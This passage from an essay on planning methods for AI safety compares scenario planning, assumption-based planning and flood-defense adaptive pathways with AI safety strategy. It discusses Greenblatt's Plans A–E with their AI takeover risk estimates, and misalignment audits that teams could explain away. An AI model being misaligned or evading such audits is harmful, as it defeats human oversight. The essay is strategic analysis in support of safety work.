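| Take-off | AI takes over AI research and improves extremely fast | Useful only if it is ready beforehand | Perhaps too weak to matter |

Hacking defenses look like the safer choice in the table because they help in at least four of the five futures. The transport agencies used the same reasoning when they looked for investments useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none. But this doesn't mean the defenses have an 80% chance of helping, because the Centre for Future Generations didn't say how likely its scenarios are and chose them partly for their relevance to policy. For instance, it left out futures in which powerful open models exist and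 nobody seriously misuses them, though it admits that such futures aren't unlikely. Someone who thinks a treaty is the only way to survive a take-off would also reasonably put the verification technology first, even though it has little use in some of the other futures.

The filtering also has odd effects. One rule excludes futures in which a single developer is a year ahead of everyone and America has only a narrow lead over China, unless there is a treaty. Under the think tank's main definitions, this seems to rule out a Chinese developer pulling a year ahead. Elsewhere the think tank defines the American lead in the opposite way, so the exclusion may be a mistake. But it writes no stories about the futures it filters out, so readers are unlikely to notice that one is missing.

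The set also isn't independent of other AI forecasts. The 20 experts included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, and Tom Davidson, who later criticized Plan A. The think tank also used *AI 2027*'s figures for computing power as an upper limit, so agreement between the two projects is weaker evidence than it looks. The group deliberately excluded people who worked directly for AI companies, which protected it from commercial interests but may have left it knowing less about what the companies were building.

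The work took about eight months and stopped in April 2025, and it includes a warning that even a month or two can substantially change the likely path of AI. Plateau already looks wrong, since it has progress flattening by late 2026, while the length of the tasks AI can complete was still growing at the same rate or faster by that spring. An advantage of having all five scenarios is that a planner can drop Plateau and keep the rest, whereas a planner who had only Plateau would have to start again.

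The writers also considered what would happen if a company crossed a danger threshold in its own scaling policy before its safeguards were ready. They weren't sure whether the company would pause or find a way to continue, and they didn't include this question among their nine main factors. Anthropic rewrote its policy less than a year later. A small group that relied on Anthropic's promise could have learned more of practical use from an afternoon on that question than from ten polished scenario endings.

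### What a field without an owner can use

Top managers at Shell could adopt scenario planning and ask the operating companies to use it, but two-thirds of Shell's decision centers didn't act on the 1972 scenarios. Nobody has that much authority over AI safety, so scenarios seem likely to prompt less action there.

Shell also revised its scenarios repeatedly, producing new sets in 1971, 1972 and 1973 that each corrected faults in the one before. It could recover from mistakes, because a company that builds too many refineries loses money but can build fewer next time. Corporate studies mostly measure average results across companies like Shell, but for AI safety the rare disaster matters more than the average. A method that raised average profits but slightly increased the chance of bankruptcy could look good in such a study, especially if the bankrupt companies dropped out of the data.

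The phantom scenarios carry over better. Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. A funder who agrees could ask what it would regret if this happened in 2033 or 2043 instead. It might have spent its whole endowment, or stopped training young researchers because it expected them not to be ready in time. It could also ask what it would regret if it planned for 2043 and the change came in 2028. Planning for too late a date may be impossible to correct, so there is good reason to give that mistake more weight, but the funder can often reduce the harm from planning for too early a date without giving up much, by keeping some money in reserve.

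Separate groups can also do scenario planning together. A research summary from the World Economic Forum (2023) describes organizations that planned jointly for the uncertainty around Brexit. The participants noticed things they would have missed separately, and began to think they could together influence some problems that had seemed beyond their control. These changes in perception don't show that they acted differently afterwards.

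A joint exercise would suit people in AI safety who disagree about the race, because they can discuss what they would do in a future without agreeing on how likely it is. Someone from a frontier developer and someone campaigning for a ban could both work through a case in which a company has lost track of its model while a rival is two months behind. They might find that the developer would stop if its rival did, and that the campaigner knows officials in the rival's country who could ask the rival to stop. Or they might find that the developer wouldn't stop under any circumstances, which the campaigner would want to know before relying on the developer.

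## Can a shared plan change as events unfold?

Any plan for AI safety depends on dozens of assumptions, such as that a developer will stop if its rival stops. Some planners decide in advance how they will notice that an assumption has failed and what they will do next. The US Army has planned this way, as have the engineers who protect London and the Netherlands from floods. Several people in AI safety have proposed looser versions, though they rarely specify who should watch for failed assumptions.

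### What a plan takes for granted

RAND developed assumption-based planning when the Army was trying to work out how it would fight 30 years ahead. Army planners had been extending current trends into a single likely future, which made little sense once the Soviet bloc began to collapse. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) start with an existing plan and ask what has to be true for it to work. Dewar's 2002 book of the same name illustrates the method's five steps with a dinner for two on a restaurant patio.

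1. **List the assumptions.** Both people are free on Friday, the restaurant has a table outside, and it won't rain.
2. **Pick out the ones that are "load-bearing" and vulnerable.** The dinner can't happen if the other person doesn't come. A spouse probably will, but a first date might not.
3. **Choose signposts.** A forecast of rain on Friday morning is a warning that the patio is in trouble.
4. **Take shaping actions, which help an assumption hold.** The planner reserves the table and has the unreliable car repaired.
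5. **Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.** The planner asks a neighbor today about borrowing a car on Friday.

Dewar finds that people think of shaping actions more easily than hedging actions. The AI safety strategy of 2024 fits this pattern. People joined Anthropic partly to influence its decisions, which is a shaping action, but few seem to have hedged by preparing for the company to weaken its promise to pause.

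A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. The Army's planners struggled to find one for a future in which the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. They thought that even UN intervention in each of the next seven conflicts wouldn't settle whether that future was arriving, so they could only keep a tally of evidence for and against it.

Shell had an easier case. It was considering a very expensive platform for the Troll gas field off Norway, and the project made sense only if gas prices stayed high. An informal European limit on Soviet oil and gas, at 35% of the market, helped keep prices high. Shell's planners thought a political thaw could end the limit, so they worked out who might lead one and watched for those people. Their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief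 economic adviser, a step nobody would have taken just to mislead Shell. The story comes from a book by Peter Schwartz, a former Shell planner, so it is another success that people had reason to remember.

There is little evidence that the method prevents surprises. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing can prove it works in the short term, so they ask only whether planners find it useful. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans in 2000 rested on the unstated assumption that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised when Dewar's team pointed this out and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

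### Flood defenses with movable dates

Assumption-based planning protects one plan. Adaptive pathways, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and others developed for water management, lay out several sequences of actions and the points at which planners can switch between them. Each action works until conditions reach a "tipping point" where it no longer does its job. The next action has to be working by then, so planners have to choose it early enough to prepare it. If a sea wall will be too low in 2070 and a replacement takes 30 years to design, approve and build, they have to choose one by 2040.

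In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018) say that a signpost should be measurable, early enough to leave time to act, and unlikely to give false alarms or miss real ones. It should also convince the people who would have to act and fit how their institution makes decisions. These aims conflict. Sea level gives an earlier and clearer signal than flood damage, but flood damage is more convincing. AI safety has the same problem, because a graph of growing AI abilities is available early but persuades few politicians, and a disaster would persuade nearly all of them but come too late.

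Planners review the dates in London's flood plan. England's Environment Agency, which manages flood risk, published the plan in 2012. It checks a set of indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. One important limit is on closures of the Thames Barrier, a row of gates that shut against very high tides. The agency wants no more than 50 closures a year on average, because more would leave too little time for maintenance. Raising the river walls upstream reduces the number needed.

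According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the Thames Barrier closed 50 times in 2013–14, but the number of closures had not increased statistically significantly over the years. Anyone who waited for the average to reach 50 a year would have seen no reason to hurry. Instead, the agency worked with Ivan Haigh of the University of Southampton on a model that simulates future closures, accounting for storms, river flow and long tidal cycles. Brand and Haigh explain in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* that the results helped move the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050.

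The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists other changes. The agency brought forward the deadline for choosing a replacement or upgrade for the barrier, from 2050 to 2040. Two options had looked best in 2012, but the others now seemed almost as good value, so the agency kept all of them open. The deadline for raising the downstream walls stayed at 2040, but the agency now allows 10 to 15 years to plan the work instead of five, so planning has to begin between 2025 and 2030 rather than in 2035.

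The Environment Agency also hedges. Its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that the agency needs rights to land for every option until it chooses one. If sea levels rise faster than expected, the agency may bring the deadlines forward, but it won't change the required wall height, which makes it harder to respond to bad news by deciding that lower walls are good enough.

Even so, the agency can't carry out the plan alone. It maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed defenses (39% by length), and landowners and other organizations maintain the rest. In much of London, an 1879 law lets it repair a neglected wall and bill the owner. Outside that area, it has no express power to force an owner to do the work.

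The Dutch national flood and water program has gone further in deciding who watches for change. Its Signal Group of experts looks for developments the plan might have to respond to and advises the program's commissioner every year. The Delta Programme's *The approach* reports that the group warned of a possible acceleration in sea-level rise, and that the responsible minister started a research program in 2019. The warning justified more research but was too uncertain to justify rebuilding the coast. Haasnoot and van ’t Klooster are members of the group, so their account of it isn't an independent evaluation.

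*How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* says that adaptive policies depend on somebody acting when necessary, as well as on noticing change. The Dutch have good measurements, a respected group of experts and a government that accepts the problem, but they still don't have all the money they need. The Delta Programme's *Choosing, sharing and adapting* puts the cost of its measures from 2015 to 2050 at about €38 billion, against an expected budget of €29 billion, and says that many planned measures against water shortages are late.

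### Greenblatt's five plans

The closest thing to a set of pathways in AI safety is *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. It sorts plans by how much political will they need and how much time that will would allow for safety work. *AI 2040* uses similar letters for its plans, but the two sets of plans aren't identical.

| Plan | Who is making an effort | Time for safety work | What they do with it |
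|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, under a strong agreement | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI improves slowly |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Concentrate on safety while the lead lasts |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Spend the lead on alignment, then hand over to AI quickly and perhaps messily |
| D | A small team inside a company | Very little | Get useful research out of AI with limited computing power, and prepare for a handover |
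| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to create political will |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D (roughly the world of 2025) and 75% under Plan E. People have drawn opposite conclusions from these figures. Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, which makes company staff and leaders especially important. *The current bottleneck is political will* points out that moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by 84%, and argues that companies under competitive pressure won't adopt even basic precautions unless somebody makes them.

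Both conclusions can follow from the same estimates, because the estimates don't show how hard it is to move from one plan to another. Suppose some research would lower the risk under Plan D from 45% to 43%. A successful campaign to move from Plan D to Plan A would lower it by 38 points, so the campaign would need about a 5% chance of success to do as much good as the research. The research is therefore the better choice for someone who thinks the campaign has a 1% chance, but not for someone who thinks it has a 10% chance.

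Nobody is responsible for announcing which plan applies. Each plan also assumes a level of willingness and an amount of time, but one can change without the other. When OpenAI paused training its strongest models in September 2026, it showed more willingness than Plan D assumes, but the pause didn't give it the lead over competitors that Plan C needs.

Detection could easily come too late. A group that checked its signposts every six months would miss a two-month lead two times out of three, because the lead would begin and end between checks. Even a nine-month lead could be two-thirds over before the group noticed it. Flood planners can wait five years between reviews, but a company following Plan C would need to review its position every week or two.

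The company would also need to know what to do once it got there. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a supplement to *AI 2040* on what a responsible company should focus on in a Plan C scenario, with notes on which decisions should change if events turn out differently. The supplement is, by its own description, a very rough draft. But most AI safety plans lack such notes, and a company would get more use from reading rough ones before an emergency than polished ones afterward.

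### Four futures, a playbook and shared obstacles

In their 2025 report, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI consider four scenarios that differ in what governments do. In the first, countries build what Barnett and Scher call an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development, and then agree to halt it. In the second, the US government runs a national project to build advanced AI before anyone else. In the third, private companies continue under light regulation. In the fourth, countries restrain each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage.

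Barnett and Scher prefer the first scenario but also ask what would have to go right in the others. A policy group could use the report to choose work that suits the scenario it expects, or work that helps in several. The off switch is attractive partly because countries could build it before agreeing on when to use it, as a hedge, like the Environment Agency's rights to land it may never build on. But governments would still have to decide when to use the switch, and they could argue about whether the danger was real until it was too late.

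Holden Karnofsky has argued against looking for a complete plan. In 2023, before joining Anthropic, he described a "playbook" of four kinds of work: alignment research, standards and monitoring, AI companies that are both successful and careful, and information security. He thought even modest results in any of them could improve the odds a little, and a big success in any of the first three could put humanity in a very good position even if the other efforts went badly. For example, an alignment method that was cheap and kept working on far more capable systems might be enough even if standards were weak and no careful company was ahead. He thought a big success in security could do the same only in a rather far-fetched case.

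Karnofsky's preference depends on his view of the odds. He suspected that people who demand a plan think most of these efforts are doomed, or that the chances of avoiding catastrophe are very low, and he didn't share that pessimism. He thought it less than 50% likely that AI would quickly become far more powerful than the people supervising it. If the first human-level systems are fairly easy to align, small improvements could matter a lot, so in Jay Bailey's terms he was treating AI safety more as a wall than as a bridge.

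The playbook is easy to follow because a security engineer can start work without waiting for anyone to decide which branch the world has reached. But it has no signposts for when to stop or switch. Carl Shulman, who discussed these ideas with Karnofsky, pointed out one reason timing matters for standards. If the effective computing power available for AI grows fourfold each year, a developer with one-sixteenth of the leader's resources can do the same dangerous thing two years later. A rule that restrains most developers but not that one delays the danger by two years, which helps only if someone uses the time.

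The four kinds of work can also interfere with each other. Karnofsky called helping AI companies the option that could do the most harm, and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. Since then, Anthropic has succeeded commercially and has weakened its safety standard, partly because of its competitors. Two of the four kinds of work therefore depended on the same company, and one may have succeeded at the expense of the other.

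John Wentworth follows his own advice to work on problems that any solution would have to solve. Much of his research is about how to find human concepts inside a trained AI, which people would need to do whether they wanted to check an AI for bad intentions or give it good ones. A researcher who works this way doesn't have to predict which plan governments or companies will follow, and can keep working when a plan fails.

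Under Wentworth's approach, no official has to announce anything, but the researcher has to judge which obstacles the plans share. Mistakes in that judgment can be hard to notice. If most of the plans a researcher knows come from the same few people, an obstacle common to those plans may reflect how those people think. A plan to halt AI development by treaty, for instance, might make little use of a way to read an AI's concepts. A simple check would be to take three plans by people who disagree and ask each person whether solving the problem would change what they did next.

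### How people avoid pulling a trigger

A trigger for changing the plan works only if people can tell whether it has been met. Anthropic's alignment researchers have described a process in which a company audits a model for signs of misalignment and, if it finds any, rewinds part of the training and tries again. If the attempts keep "failing in consistent ways", the company changes its plans. This is sensible, but the researchers don't say how many failures are enough, and a team that wants to release the model can avoid changing its plans by describing the latest failure as a new kind.

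People also get used to bad news. The speaker in *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it* admits that he lost sight of how terrible a 10–20% chance of AI takeover is. It had come to seem low because his own estimate was once much higher and many of the people he argued with were still more pessimistic. Someone like him might have said in advance that everything should stop at a 10% risk, and then felt relieved at an estimate above that.

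The people in charge sometimes explain away clear evidence. A comment in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* raises this as a weakness of Plan A, despite the plan's unusually good verification system. *AI risk agility plans*, a proposal for planning that can respond to events, calls for independent planners, so that nobody can press them to pretend that things are going well. It also recommends making one named person responsible for the overall plan. It cautions that if a pause is already the right answer, more planning could become an excuse for delay.

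Flood planners have an advantage over AI safety planners because sea levels don't change in response to their reports. A company that knows which sentence in its safety policy an outsider is watching can keep that sentence and change the definition it depends on.

### One assumption, from signpost to next step

Suppose several AI safety groups are relying on companies to keep their voluntary commitments. The following arrangement is an example with invented thresholds.

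| Part | What the groups agree |
|---|---|
| Assumption | A frontier developer will delay a model if the safeguards it promised aren't ready |
| Signpost | Changes to developers' published policies, and releases that break them |
| First threshold | A developer adds or widens an exception to its promise to delay |
| Second threshold | A developer drops the promise, turns it into a recommendation, or releases a model without the promised safeguard |
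| Observer | One named person at an organization that takes no money from AI companies, who rules within two weeks and publishes the reasons |
| Shaping action | Employees and large customers ask developers to put the promise into binding contracts |
| Hedge | After the first threshold, lawyers draft a law that would make the promise compulsory, and funders set aside money to campaign for it |
| Next branch | After the second threshold, the groups stop counting on voluntary delays and campaign for the law |

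The observer should ask whether the company may now go ahead in a situation where the old policy would have made it stop. This question is narrower than "Has the company weakened its policy?", which invites a long argument like the one over Anthropic's February 2026 policy. A reader can answer yes to the narrower question and still think the change was wise.

Anthropic crossed the first threshold in October 2024 and the second in February 2026. If a law takes a year to draft and pass, groups that started after the first change could have had one by October 2025, rather than February 2027 if they had waited for the second. But good thresholds are easy to choose in hindsight. Anthropic also revises its policy often, and an observer who raised the alarm over every edit would soon be ignored. So the first threshold should lead only to small steps that the groups won't regret if nothing happens.

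The next branch also rests on assumptions, including that a legislature is willing to pass the law. After the November 2024 election, the groups would probably have had to take their draft to a state government or to Brussels, and lawyers who had written only a federal bill would have had to start again.
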